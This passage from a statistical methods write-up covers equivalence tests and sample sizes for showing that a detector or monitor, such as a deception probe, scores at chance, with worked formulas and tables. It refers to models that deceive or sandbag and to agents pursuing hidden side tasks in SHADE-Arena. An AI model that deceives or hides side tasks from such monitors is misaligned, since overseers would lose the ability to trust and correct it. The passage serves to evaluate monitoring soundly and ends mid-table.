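So far the margin has applied to single outputs. But someone who suspects a user account or a model can often collect many outputs from it and average their scores. If all the outputs are independent, averaging k of them leaves the difference between the two means unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √k. Under the normal model, the AUROC for telling positive sources from negative ones is then:

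AUROC after k outputs = Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(AUROC for one output))

| AUROC for one output | After 10 outputs | After 100 outputs | After 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 is nearly useless for judging one answer but good at judging a source from 100 answers. No positive margin is safe if a detector can combine an unlimited number of outputs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that, unless human and machine text have identical distributions, the AUROC of the best possible detector approaches 1 as it sees more samples.

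Evaluators therefore have to set the margin for the unit their claim is about. The unit is an output if the monitor blocks individual answers, and a conversation if a moderator reads a whole chat before deciding whether to suspend a user. If an auditor wants to know whether a model is sandbagging, the unit is the model, and the auditor may be able to draw thousands of outputs from it. Near 0.5, the margin for a single output is roughly the margin for the source divided by √k, where k is the number of outputs from that source. To claim that nobody could identify a source from 100 outputs with an AUROC above 0.55, evaluators would have to show that the AUROC for one output is within 0.005 of chance, which takes far more positives than a margin of 0.05.

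In practice, combining many outputs raises the AUROC less reliably than the formula implies. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model, Pythia 6.9B, had trained on particular texts. For arXiv papers, the AUROC was 0.528 for a single paragraph and 0.943 for a collection of 500 documents. For Hacker News, it rose from 0.511 to 0.709, with large differences between runs. If each document counts as one independent output, the formula gives 0.94 for arXiv and 0.73 for Hacker News. This agreement may be partly luck, since a document has several paragraphs and an appendix puts the arXiv paragraph figure at 0.557. For FreeLaw legal documents, the AUROC was 0.526 for a paragraph and only 0.551 for 500 documents, where the formula gives 0.93.

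Banaei and colleagues found a smaller shortfall. Averaging over 10 documents raised the AUROC of their strongest comparison from 0.767 to 0.949, below the predicted 0.99. When they replaced the twin with an earlier published version of the model, which an outsider could obtain, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.771, below the predicted 0.80.

The formula also assumes that every output from a positive source shows the target behaviour. If a deceptive model deceives in only 10% of its answers, its average score shifts a tenth as much as it would if every answer were deceptive. With an AUROC of 0.55 per output, averaging 100 answers then gives an AUROC of only about 0.55 for the model. Evaluators who can estimate the share of deceptive answers should include it when they calculate the margin.

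Averaging also makes differences unrelated to the behaviour easier to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, arXiv papers that were never inserted still became more likely under the trained model, because it had been trained on other arXiv papers. This shift was larger than the effect of inserting a paper (0.042 against 0.023 in log-likelihood per token). An auditor who compared arXiv papers with documents of another kind could mistake an effect of subject matter for evidence that the model was trained on those papers, and a larger collection would make the mistake look more certain. Likewise, if deceptive answers in a test set are longer than honest ones, a high AUROC after averaging over 100 outputs may reflect their length.

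### Whether any margin is arbitrary

A critic could object that this only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. There is no practical difference between an AUROC of 0.549 and one of 0.551, and a company that wanted 16 deceptive answers a month instead of 25 would have set a margin of 0.05. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same results show that the detector is at chance.

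Evaluators who set no margin and rely on a non-significant result still accept a range of AUROC estimates as chance, about 0.37 to 0.63 with 20 positives and 0.25 to 0.75 with five. Nobody chose these limits, and they widen as the number of positives falls and the evidence weakens.

Stating the margin also lets readers dispute it. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug meant to replace warfarin for preventing strokes. The researchers had decided in advance that ximelagatran would count as no worse if its rate of strokes and related events was less than 2 percentage points higher than warfarin's. Both trials met this standard, but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous and also raised concerns about liver damage, and the FDA refused approval.

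An equivalence margin needs a stated reason. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review of 122 equivalence studies in psychology, of which only 23 justified their margin. They argue that an equivalence test is only as valuable as its margin and the justification for it. An evaluator should report the margin, the reason for it and the confidence interval, so that a reader who prefers a narrower margin can apply it to the same interval. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* suggests neutral wording for readers who may not accept the justification. For a monitor, an evaluator could write "we rejected AUROCs below 0.40 and above 0.60" without claiming that every value in between is meaningless.

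### Why a margin widened after the results invalidates the test

The test's 5% error limit holds only if the margin does not depend on the results. Campbell and Gustafson show this with an extreme case in which researchers look at the confidence interval and then choose a margin just wide enough to contain it, so the test always passes, whatever the true effect.

Less extreme changes to the margin also make false passes more likely. Suppose evaluators with 100 deceptive answers and 5,000 honest ones plan to use δ = 0.10, and the monitor's true AUROC is 0.60, just large enough to matter. The standard error is about 0.03, so the test passes only if the estimate is below about 0.55, which happens 5% of the time. If the evaluators widen δ to 0.15 whenever the first test fails, any estimate below about 0.60 passes, which happens about half the time.

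Narrowing the margin after seeing the results is less of a problem than widening it. Campbell and Gustafson quote European drug regulators on a trial with preset limits of 0.80 and 1.25 and a 90% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.15. The regulators would accept the narrower range as a finding, but would not let researchers widen the limits to fit an interval that started at 0.75. But evaluators should not set a very wide margin in advance and then advertise the narrowest one that passes, because an identical second study would meet that narrowest margin only about half the time.

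The margin should be independent of the data, and fixing it in advance is the simplest way to ensure this. Campbell and Gustafson describe a case in which the makers of an inhaled insulin had set no margin for showing that it was no worse than another treatment. The FDA's statistician applied the agency's standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar), and the drug passed. AUROC has no comparable standard, because how much separation is harmless depends on the use. Campbell and Gustafson advise researchers to let an independent party set the margin, because researchers have an interest in the outcome. Evaluators who have already seen their results and have no independent margin can still report the confidence interval without claiming to have passed an equivalence test.

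## How many positives the test needs

With plenty of negatives, a 5% significance level and 80% power, an equivalence test with margin δ needs about 0.714/δ² positives. The company that chose δ = 0.10 for its monitor needs 72 deceptive answers. With δ = 0.05, it would need 286.

### The planning formula

The test passes when the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin, which means that the AUROC estimate must lie within δ − 1.645 · SE of 0.5. If the detector really is at chance and the estimate is approximately normal, the probability of passing is:

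Power = 2Φ(δ/SE − 1.645) − 1

When δ/SE is below 1.645, the interval is too wide to fit within the margin, so the power is zero. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) derives a power function of this form for comparing the AUROCs of two training methods, and the same algebra works for comparing one AUROC with 0.5.

For 80% power, Φ(δ/SE − 1.645) must equal 0.90. The 20% of failures consist of 10% in which the estimate is too high and 10% in which it is too low. Since Φ(1.282) = 0.90, δ must be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926 standard errors. In general, with α for the level of the test, 1 − β for the power and z(p) for the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p:

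δ/SE = z(1 − α) + z(1 − β/2)

With unlimited negatives, the squared standard error at chance is 1/(12m), so:

m = [z(1 − α) + z(1 − β/2)]² / (12δ²) = 0.714/δ²

For δ = 0.05, this gives 286 positives and a standard error of 0.017. The 90% interval extends 0.028 on either side of the estimate, so the test passes if the estimate falls between 0.478 and 0.522, which happens 80% of the time.

Planners used to ordinary significance tests may put z(1 − β) in the formula instead of z(1 − β/2). For δ = 0.05, that gives 207 positives and a true power of only 60%.

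| Margin δ | 80% power | 90% power | 80% power, equal numbers of each class | 80% power, worst-case variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72 | 91 | 143 | 215 |
| 0.05 | 286 | 361 | 571 | 857 |
| 0.03 | 793 | 1,003 | 1,586 | 2,379 |
| 0.02 | 1,785 | 2,255 | 3,569 | 5,353 |
| 0.01 | 7,137 | 9,019 | 14,274 | 21,410 |

All the figures are numbers of positives. Every column except the equal-numbers column assumes unlimited negatives. The figures leave out the 1/(12mn) term in the variance, and including it would add at most one positive.

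Halving the margin quadruples the number of positives the test needs. The margins that follow from averaging many outputs are the narrowest, so they need the most positives. In the earlier example, where a detector can average 100 outputs from one source, the margin is 0.005 and the test needs about 28,500 positives.

The last column uses the upper limit on the variance, 1/(4m). Few evaluators need to plan for this case, because a detector that reaches the limit separates the classes even though its AUROC is 0.5. But if a pilot shows that the positives' placement values cluster near 0 and 1, the test needs between 286 and 857 positives.

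### How many negatives to score for each positive

With a limited number of negatives, the requirement applies to both classes together:

1/m + 1/n = δ²/0.714

For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1/285.5. An evaluator with 500 positives needs 666 negatives, and one with 300 positives needs about 5,900. With 285 positives, no number of negatives is enough for 80% power.

If there are r negatives for each positive (n = rm), the formula becomes m = 0.714(1 + 1/r)/δ². At δ = 0.05, raising r from 1 to 4 reduces the number of positives needed from 571 to 357, and raising it to 10 reduces the number to about 314. Raising r from 10 to 100 reduces it by only another 25.

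Bürkner, Doebler and Holling (2022), in *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test*, prove that, for a fixed total number of outputs, the test has the most power with as many positives as negatives, provided the two groups' distributions are symmetric and have the same shape. Their formula for unequal groups implies that a 4:1 ratio takes 56% more outputs than a 1:1 ratio for the same power. But evaluators rarely want to minimise the total, because a positive usually takes much more work to obtain than a negative. A person may have to read a long transcript to confirm that an answer is deceptive, while honest answers are plentiful.

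Suppose each positive costs c₊ and each negative costs c₋. The total cost is c₊m + c₋rm. Substituting the formula for m gives:

Cost = (0.714/δ²) · (c₊ + c₋ + r·c₋ + c₊/r)

Only the last two terms depend on r. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the cheapest ratio:

n/m = √(c₊/c₋)

The table applies this to δ = 0.05 and 80% power, with a cost of $20 for each positive and $0.20 for each negative.

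| Negatives per positive | Positives | Negatives | Total outputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 571 | 1,142 | $11,534 |
| 4 | 357 | 1,428 | 1,785 | $7,426 |
| 10 | 314 | 3,140 | 3,454 | $6,908 |
| 25 | 297 | 7,425 | 7,722 | $7,425 |
| 100 | 289 | 28,900 | 29,189 | $11,560 |

A positive costs 100 times as much as a negative, so the cheapest ratio is 10 negatives per positive. Any ratio from 4 to 25 costs at most 7.5% more than that, so evaluators need only a rough estimate of the two costs.

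The square-root rule is well known in other fields. *Cost-Efficient Multiply Matched Case-Control Study Designs* gives it for medical studies that match each patient with several healthy controls. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-minimizing sample size allocation for comparing two proportions*, derive a version for clinical trials, including equivalence trials. In their example, one treatment costs $100 per patient and the other $900. Replacing two groups of 132 patients with 268 on the cheap treatment and 83 on the expensive one cuts the cost by 23%. Their version has a factor for unequal variances, which cancels for the AUROC test because both classes contribute equally to the variance when the AUROC is at chance.

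The rule assumes that evaluators can pay for more positives. If the number of positives is fixed and negatives are nearly free, evaluators should score as many negatives as is convenient and then calculate what margin the result can support.

### When the detector is slightly off chance

The formula assumes a true AUROC of exactly 0.5, but few real detectors are exactly at chance. With a margin of 0.05, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.52 still counts as performing at chance by the evaluators' definition. But it is much less likely to pass the test than a monitor at exactly 0.5, because its estimated AUROC varies around a value only 0.03 below the upper limit.

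Let Δ be the distance of the true AUROC from 0.5. Knopov and Shvai's power function becomes:

Power = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

The table gives the results for δ = 0.05 and unlimited negatives. They are the same for a true AUROC equally far below 0.5.

| True AUROC | Power with 286 positives | Positives needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 286 |
| 0.51 | 73% | 337 |
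| 0.52 | 54% | 573 |
| 0.53 | 32% | 1,289 |
| 0.54 | 14% | 5,153 |

The test needs twice as many positives if the true AUROC is 0.52 rather than 0.5, and more than four times as many if it is 0.53. A study sized for exactly 0.5 has little better than an even chance of passing at 0.52, so evaluators who expect a small amount of signal need a larger sample.

Simple formulas for this case can give too few or too many positives. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, uses z(1 − β/2) when the true difference is zero and z(1 − β) when it is not, with δ − Δ in place of δ. For a true AUROC of 0.52 this gives the correct 573. For 0.505 it gives 255, fewer than the 286 needed at exactly 0.5, and the real power with 255 is about 72%. The formula leaves out failures at the further limit, which are still common when the true AUROC is this close to 0.5.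 Shieh uses it only as the starting point for a search with the exact power function. Luo and colleagues use z(1 − β/2) whatever the true difference, which is safe but would require 793 positives at 0.52. It is easier to put the planned numbers into the full power function and increase m until the power is high enough.

Riesthuis's tutorial on ROC power analysis provides a check on these calculations. Riesthuis simulated a memory test with 200 studied and 200 new items, rated on a six-point scale, and used an equivalence limit of 0.60. The equivalence test passed in 93% of simulations when the true AUROC was 0.50 and in 80% when it was 0.53. The power function gives 93% and 78% for the same two AUROCs.

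### The rule of 100 events

Medical researchers often follow the rule of thumb that testing a prediction model on new patients requires at least 100 who had the event and 100 who did not. *External validation of clinical prediction models* traces this rule to Steyerberg, who preferred more than 250 of each. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset to see how well each size measured the performance of six published models. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

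With δ = 0.05, 100 positives and 100 negatives are too few for a chance-level claim. The standard error is 0.041 and the 90% interval extends 0.067 on each side of the estimate, so the test fails even if the estimate is exactly 0.500. It could pass only if the estimated standard error were about a quarter too small, which would almost never happen when positives and negatives have identical continuous score distributions. Even with unlimited negatives, 100 positives give only 7% power.

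| Positives | Negatives | Power at δ = 0.05 | Power at δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 58% |
| 100 | Unlimited | 7% | 93% |
| 200 | 200 | 7% | 93% |
| 200 | Unlimited | 58% | above 99% |
| 250 | 250 | 23% | 97% |
| 250 | Unlimited | 73% | above 99% |

The rule works better for ordinary validation, which it was made for. With 100 events and 100 non-events, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.90, which is far enough from 0.5 to show that the model is useful. Showing that a model performs at chance leaves much less room for error, because both ends of the interval have to stay within 0.05 of 0.5. Even for ordinary validation, Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) warn in *powerROC* that such rules can produce samples that are too small or needlessly large.

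Grolleau and colleagues recommend planning for a 95% confidence interval no more than 0.1 wide. For a detector at chance, this takes about 130 positives with unlimited negatives. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would then have only 25% power, even though an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 matches that margin, because the estimate would have to land very close to 0.5 for the test to show equivalence.

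Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, explain that a researcher who wants the lower confidence limit to stay above some value has only a 50% chance of success if the planned interval just reaches that value on average. This is because the estimate falls below the true AUROC half the time. An equivalence test has even lower power because both limits must stay within the margin. At δ = 0.05, about 90 positives give a 90% interval that extends exactly δ on each side of the estimate. Any deviation of the estimate from 0.5 then pushes one end outside the margin, so the power is zero. Reaching 80% power takes about three times as many positives.

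### Wellek's test

Two one-sided tests are not the most powerful way to test equivalence. *A New Approach to Equivalence Assessment in Standard Comparative Bioavailability Trials* (Wellek, 1996) proposed an alternative that tests the same hypotheses with a different critical value.

The two one-sided tests pass when the estimate is less than δ/SE − 1.645 standard errors from 0.5. Wellek's test passes when it is less than C standard errors from 0.5, where C is chosen so that a detector exactly at the edge of the margin passes 5% of the time:

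Φ(C − δ/SE) − Φ(−C − δ/SE) = 0.05

C is always greater than zero, so the test can pass however few positives there are. With 100 positives, unlimited negatives and δ = 0.05, C is 0.27 and the power is 22%, compared with 7% for the two one-sided tests. In a study planned for 80% power, the two critical values are almost identical and both tests need 286 positives.

The extra power of Wellek's test in small samples is of limited use. With 100 positives, the test passes if the estimate is within 0.008 of 0.5, but the 90% interval may then reach 0.555. Readers who see that interval will doubt the claim, with some reason, because a pass is only moderate evidence. A detector at chance passes 22% of the time, and one with an AUROC of 0.55 passes 5% of the time. The two one-sided tests are the better choice for most evaluators because anyone can check the result against the reported interval.

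Wellek's simulations suggest that his test keeps its error rate at the intended level with samples as small as 10. An implementation is available as the function `mawi` in the R package EQUIVNONINF. Its documentation, Wellek and Ziegler (2021), in *mawi*, includes an example with 12 values in each group. The equivalence range is lopsided, running from 0.1382 below ½ to 0.2602 above it, or from 0.3618 to 0.7602. The calculation has four steps:

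1. A value from the first group is higher in 60 of the 144 pairs, so the AUROC estimate, with the first group as the positives, is 0.4167. Its estimated standard error is 0.1113.
2. The centre of the equivalence range is 0.561, and each limit is 0.1992 from it, or 1.79 standard errors.
3. The critical value C for 1.79 standard errors is 0.3008.
4. The estimate is 0.144 from the centre, or 1.30 standard errors. This is more than 0.3008, so the test does not establish equivalence.

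The 90% interval, from 0.234 to 0.600, gives the same result because it extends below 0.3618. Because the range is lopsided, the test would pass only for estimates between about 0.528 and 0.594, so even an estimate of exactly 0.5 would fail. For a chance-level claim, evaluators should set both limits to δ and enter the positives as the first group. With equal limits, the example data would pass only if the margin were at least about 0.27.

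The function has two drawbacks, both visible in its source code, EQUIVNONINF's *R/mawi.R* (2021). First, it counts a tie as 0 instead of ½, because the test assumes continuous scores. If a judge at chance gives 90% of outputs a 1 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other scores, 81% of pairs are ties, and `mawi` would estimate its AUROC as about 0.09. Second, the function loops over every pair of negatives for every positive, which takes about 3.6 billion steps with 286 positives and 5,000 negatives. Evaluators can avoid both problems by computing the AUROC and its standard error from placement values, which takes a fraction of a second, and then computing C with `sqrt(qchisq(0.05, 1, (delta/SE)^2))`.

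EQUIVNONINF has a separate function for tied scores, documented in *Distribution-free two-sample equivalence test for tied data*. Its margin applies to the share of untied pairs in which the first group's value is higher. An AUROC margin must be divided by the proportion of untied pairs to convert it to this scale, so for the judge above, 0.05 becomes about 0.26. Entering 0.05 directly would test a far stricter claim than intended.

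### When to simulate instead

The formula is enough for a fixed detector with continuous scores, independent outputs and at least several dozen positives. In other cases, simulation is safer. The evaluator generates many artificial test sets, runs the planned analysis on each and counts how often the equivalence test passes.

Tied scores are a common reason to simulate. *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test* (Happ, Bathke and Brunner, 2018) compares sample-size methods on a trial whose outcome had three categories, with most patients in the lowest. With a standard formula for continuous data, detecting the expected difference with 90% power required 5,334 patients. With the paper's method, which allows for ties, it required 1,754. The tie correction described earlier accounts for nearly all of the gap, because it multiplies the variance by about 0.33 for these data.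 An evaluator whose judge gives most outputs the same score would also need fewer positives than the continuous-data formula gives.

Simulation is also useful when outputs share prompts, when the margin applies to something other than the whole AUROC (such as the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate), or when the claim covers more than one fixed detector. For example, a researcher may want to claim that a certain type of probe is at chance. Retraining the probe with a different random seed changes its AUROC, and adding positives doesn't reduce that variation, so the researcher would have to train several probes. If AUROCs vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, a test of one probe at δ = 0.05 has at most 61% power, even with unlimited positives and a known standard deviation.

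Knopov and Shvai give a real example of this problem. An earlier study by Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two training runs for each. The average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed (p = 0.33). The test set had 10,000 ordinary images and thousands of unusual ones, so its size was not the main limitation. Given how much the runs varied, the test had only about a 3% chance of passing. For 80% power, it would have needed 12 runs per method even if both methods had the same true AUROC.

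The steps for a simulation are as follows.

1. **Fix the test.** Choose δ, the level, the target power and the true AUROCs to plan for, such as 0.50 and 0.52.
2. **Choose the score distributions.** If the evaluator has already scored many negatives, their scores can serve for both classes, because a detector with no information gives positives and negatives the same distribution. No positives are needed at this stage.
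3. **Add a signal if the true AUROC is not 0.5.** With normally distributed scores, raise the positives' mean by √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations, which is 0.07 for an AUROC of 0.52. With real scores that have few ties, draw two scores for some of the positives and keep the higher one. The higher of two scores beats a random negative two-thirds of the time, so doing this for 12% of positives gives an AUROC of 0.52.
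4. **Draw a test set.** Use the planned numbers of positives and negatives, and copy any structure the real data will have, such as several outputs per prompt.
5. **Run the planned analysis.** Compute the AUROC and its 90% interval by the same method that will be used on the real data, and record whether the interval lies inside the margin.
6. **Repeat and adjust.** The share of passes is the estimated power. With 1,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, its standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.4. Increase the number of positives until the power reaches the target.
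7. **Check the error rate.** Repeat the simulation with the true AUROC at each edge of the margin, 0.45 and 0.55 for δ = 0.05. The test should pass no more than about 5% of the time. If it passes more often, the interval is too narrow and the analysis needs to change before any data come in.

Pilot data that include positives can make the score distributions more realistic. Grolleau and colleagues' tool draws scores with replacement from a pilot set to imitate larger studies, and can reweight them to change the proportion of positives. They use it to compare two models, but the same resampling works for an equivalence test. However, a small pilot gives an imprecise AUROC. If 20 pilot positives happen to give an AUROC of 0.57, that becomes the true AUROC in the simulation. It lies outside the equivalence margin at δ = 0.05, so no number of positives will produce adequate power. Evaluators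 should therefore adjust the pilot scores to match the AUROC they are planning for.

The variance estimated from a pilot is also uncertain. In Knopov and Shvai's experiments, putting that estimate straight into the formula often gave too few training runs, and using an upper confidence limit for the variance instead substantially reduced the problem. Someone planning from a few dozen pilot positives can also use the upper limit.

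Few researchers publish enough detail for others to check how they chose their sample sizes. Riesthuis cites a review of 239 eyewitness-memory experiments that used ROC curves. Only 65 included a power analysis, and only three of those analyses could be fully reproduced from the published information. An evaluator can make a power analysis reproducible by publishing the simulation code, the equivalence margin, the assumed true AUROC and the planned numbers of positives and negatives.

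## Shared prompts and the effective number of positives

The planning formula treats positives as independent, but in practice they seldom are. Once evaluators find a prompt on which a model deceives, the easiest way to get more deceptive answers is to sample that prompt again. Ten answers containing the same lie about the same set of accounts share a subject and much of their wording, so a monitor tends to give them similar scores. If it ranks one of them above 90% of honest answers, it probably ranks the other nine high too. The ten answers therefore provide a lot of information about how the monitor performs on that prompt, but much less about how it performs on deception elsewhere.

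### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the placement values of two positives from the same prompt. It equals the share of variance in placement values that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0 the prompt makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 all positives from a prompt have the same placement value.

Suppose J prompts supply k positives each, so that m = Jk. With plenty of negatives, the AUROC estimate is the mean of m placement values, each with variance σ². Each value has a covariance of ρσ² with the k − 1 others from its prompt and zero with the rest, so:

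Var(Â) = (σ²/m) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing m by it gives the effective number of positives. For 300 positives from 30 prompts with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective number of positives is about 81.

| Positives per prompt | Positives from 30 prompts | Effective number at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 |
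| 5 | 150 | 68 |
| 10 | 300 | 81 |
| 20 | 600 | 90 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 98 |

The effective number of positives stays below J/ρ, which is 100 here, however many answers the evaluators sample from these prompts. Another 100 positives from the same 30 prompts would raise it from 81 to 85, while 100 from ten new prompts would raise it to 108.

Ignoring the clustering makes false passes more likely. With δ = 0.05, evaluators who treat the 300 positives as independent calculate a standard error of 0.017, but the real one is 0.032. Their test would pass a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.55 about 18% of the time instead of 5%. With the correct standard error, no monitor could pass, because the 90% interval would extend 0.053 on each side of the estimate, which is more than δ.

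The table shows the cost of reaching 80% power at δ = 0.05, assuming each new prompt costs $50 to write and check and each positive costs another $20.

| Positives per prompt | Prompts | Positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 286 | $20,020 |
| 2 | 186 | 372 | $16,740 |
| 5 | 126 | 630 | $18,900 |
| 10 | 106 | 1,060 | $26,500 |
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 | $94,500 |

The number of positives per prompt that minimises total cost is √[(cost of a prompt / cost of a positive) · (1 − ρ)/ρ], or 2.4 in this example. The test needs at least 86 prompts, however many positives are sampled from each.

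Evaluators can estimate ρ from a pilot with several positives per prompt. The estimate is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W), where k is the number of positives per prompt, and B and W are the between-prompt and within-prompt mean squares from a one-way analysis of variance of the placement values. Evaluators who have no positives yet can get a rough estimate from several honest answers per prompt.

The design effect also depends on how evenly the positives are spread across prompts. When prompts supply different numbers of positives, k in the formula becomes Σk²/Σk. If one of the 30 prompts supplied 155 positives and the others five each, the total would still be 300, but the effective number would be 12. Giving every prompt equal weight would raise the effective number to about 69, but the AUROC would then describe an average prompt instead of an average positive.

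Scoring the same answer repeatedly adds even less information than sampling the same prompt repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how closely language models' repeated ratings of an item agree. On one benchmark the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings provided as much information as between one and two independent ones. Averaging ten ratings of a positive answer can make a judge's score less noisy, but the evaluators still have only one positive.

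### Variance estimates for clustered data

*Nonparametric analysis of clustered ROC curve data* (Obuchowski, 1997) extended DeLong's variance estimate to data with several test results per patient. Its simulations showed that tests which assume independence reject too often when results from the same patient are correlated. In a model evaluation, responses to the same prompt correspond to results from the same patient.

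The method starts from the same values for positives and negatives as DeLong's estimate. For each prompt i, Pᵢ is the sum of its positives' values after subtracting the AUROC estimate from each, and Nᵢ is the same sum for its negatives. Then:

Var(Â) ≈ ΣPᵢ²/m² + ΣNᵢ²/n² + 2ΣPᵢNᵢ/(mn)

Summing the deviations before squaring accounts for the clustering. If a prompt's ten positives all have high placement values, their deviations add up to one large Pᵢ. The Cleveland Clinic's *Fortran Program to Estimate the Area Under Two ROC Curves* also multiplies each sum by a small correction for the number of clusters.

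The last term is for prompts that supply both classes, and it can be positive or negative. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces Obuchowski's example, in which two readers rated 65 arteries from 36 patients, 29 of them diseased. For the first reader, the three terms are 45, 62 and 10 millionths, which gives a standard error of 0.0108. For the second reader, they are 32, 63 and −1 millionths, which gives 0.0097.

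The alternative is to resample whole prompts:

1. Draw J prompts at random with replacement from the J in the test set.
2. Keep every output from each prompt drawn, and include a prompt's outputs twice if it comes up twice.
3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the 90% interval.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this on simulated blood tests with six samples from each of 100 animals. In one set of simulations, all six samples from an animal had the same infection status, the true AUROC was 0.75, and differences between animals made up 45% of the variance in scores. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals, which resample single observations, contained the true AUROC 74% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals from resampling whole animals. When differences between animals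 made up 98% of the variance, the ordinary intervals contained the true AUROC only 57% of the time. Pang and colleagues note that the widely used R package pROC resamples single observations.

They also tried resampling animals and then samples within each animal. With almost no clustering, those intervals covered the true AUROC about 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary, and an equivalence test based on them would lose power.

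Obuchowski's formula and resampling both work less well with few clusters. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations with 20 families in which both methods' 95% intervals covered the true AUROC about 93.5% of the time. Evaluators with few prompts can widen a formula-based interval by using a t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom for J prompts, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.70 for 30 prompts and 1.77 for 14.

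*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a similar estimator that can be used to set a limit on the detection rate at a fixed threshold. It covers accuracy, sensitivity and other measures based on counts of right and wrong classifications. It allows any dependence within a cluster but assumes that clusters are independent and that none dominates the sample.

### When positives and negatives share prompts

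If a prompt raises the scores of its deceptive and honest answers equally, the two effects cancel in the AUROC. How much they cancel depends on ρ′, the correlation between the ranks of a positive and a negative from the same prompt. With k positives and l negatives from each of J prompts, the variance near chance is approximately:

Var(Â) ≈ (1/12) · {[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/m + [1 + (l − 1)ρ]/n − 2ρ′/J}

The table applies this to 300 positives and 300 negatives. In every row except the first, ρ is 0.3 and each prompt used for a class supplies ten outputs of that class.

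| Source of the outputs | ρ′ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 different prompts | – | 0.024 |
| 30 prompts for positives, 30 others for negatives | – | 0.045 |
| The same 30 prompts, with equal effects on both classes | 0.3 | 0.020 |
| The same 30 prompts, with partly shared effects | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| The same 30 prompts, with unrelated effects | 0 | 0.045 |
| The same 30 prompts, with opposite effects | −0.3 | 0.061 |

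If a monitor responds to the subject of a prompt but not to deception, the prompt affects scores equally in both classes, so ρ′ equals ρ. In that case, 300 honest answers to the same 30 prompts give a more precise estimate than an unlimited number of honest answers to other prompts, which would give a standard error of 0.032. Sharing prompts also prevents differences in subject matter from being mistaken for a signal of deception.

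The cancellation fails if the monitor detects deception on some prompts but ranks deceptive responses below honest ones on others. The AUROC may still average 0.5, but another 30 prompts could give a very different average. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that sharing prompts has reduced the variance. Obuchowski's formula and resampling by prompt both account for the actual correlation.

Simulations show the benefit of mixed clusters. In Pang and colleagues' simulation of 100 animals, the whole-animal interval was 0.136 wide when every animal supplied only one class, and 0.115 wide when 60 of the animals each supplied one uninfected and five infected samples. Bay and colleagues assigned the outcome at random to each measurement, so many people supplied both classes. Intervals that ignored the clustering still covered the true AUROC 93.8% of the time on average, even though scores from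 the same person had a correlation of 0.80.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used a matched design for one of the tests of deception probes in *Telling FIBS*. They sampled each question, with a hint attached, up to 16 times to get one honest and one deceptive answer, which left 197 to 601 pairs, depending on the model. An equivalence test with δ = 0.05 needs 571 positives and 571 negatives if all are unrelated, but only 400 pairs if ρ′ is 0.3.

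### Steps, episodes or scenarios

The main test in *Telling FIBS* has more than two levels. It uses SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and, in some runs, also pursues a hidden side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues planned 700 episodes per model, with 25 honest and 25 attack episodes in each of 14 scenarios. The probes score every step. In an attack episode, the first step that a judge model marks as side-task work and all later steps are positives. All other steps, including every step of an honest episode, are negatives.

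For the agent Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, this produced 4,807 positive steps from 349 attack episodes, and 16,896 negative steps. The probes' AUROCs were far above 0.5, so counting episodes instead of steps hardly affects the conclusion that they work. This choice would matter a great deal for a claim that another monitor was at chance on the same data. The margins below are for 80% power and leave out the error from the negatives.

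| What counts as one independent positive | Effective number | Margin δ |
|---|---|---|
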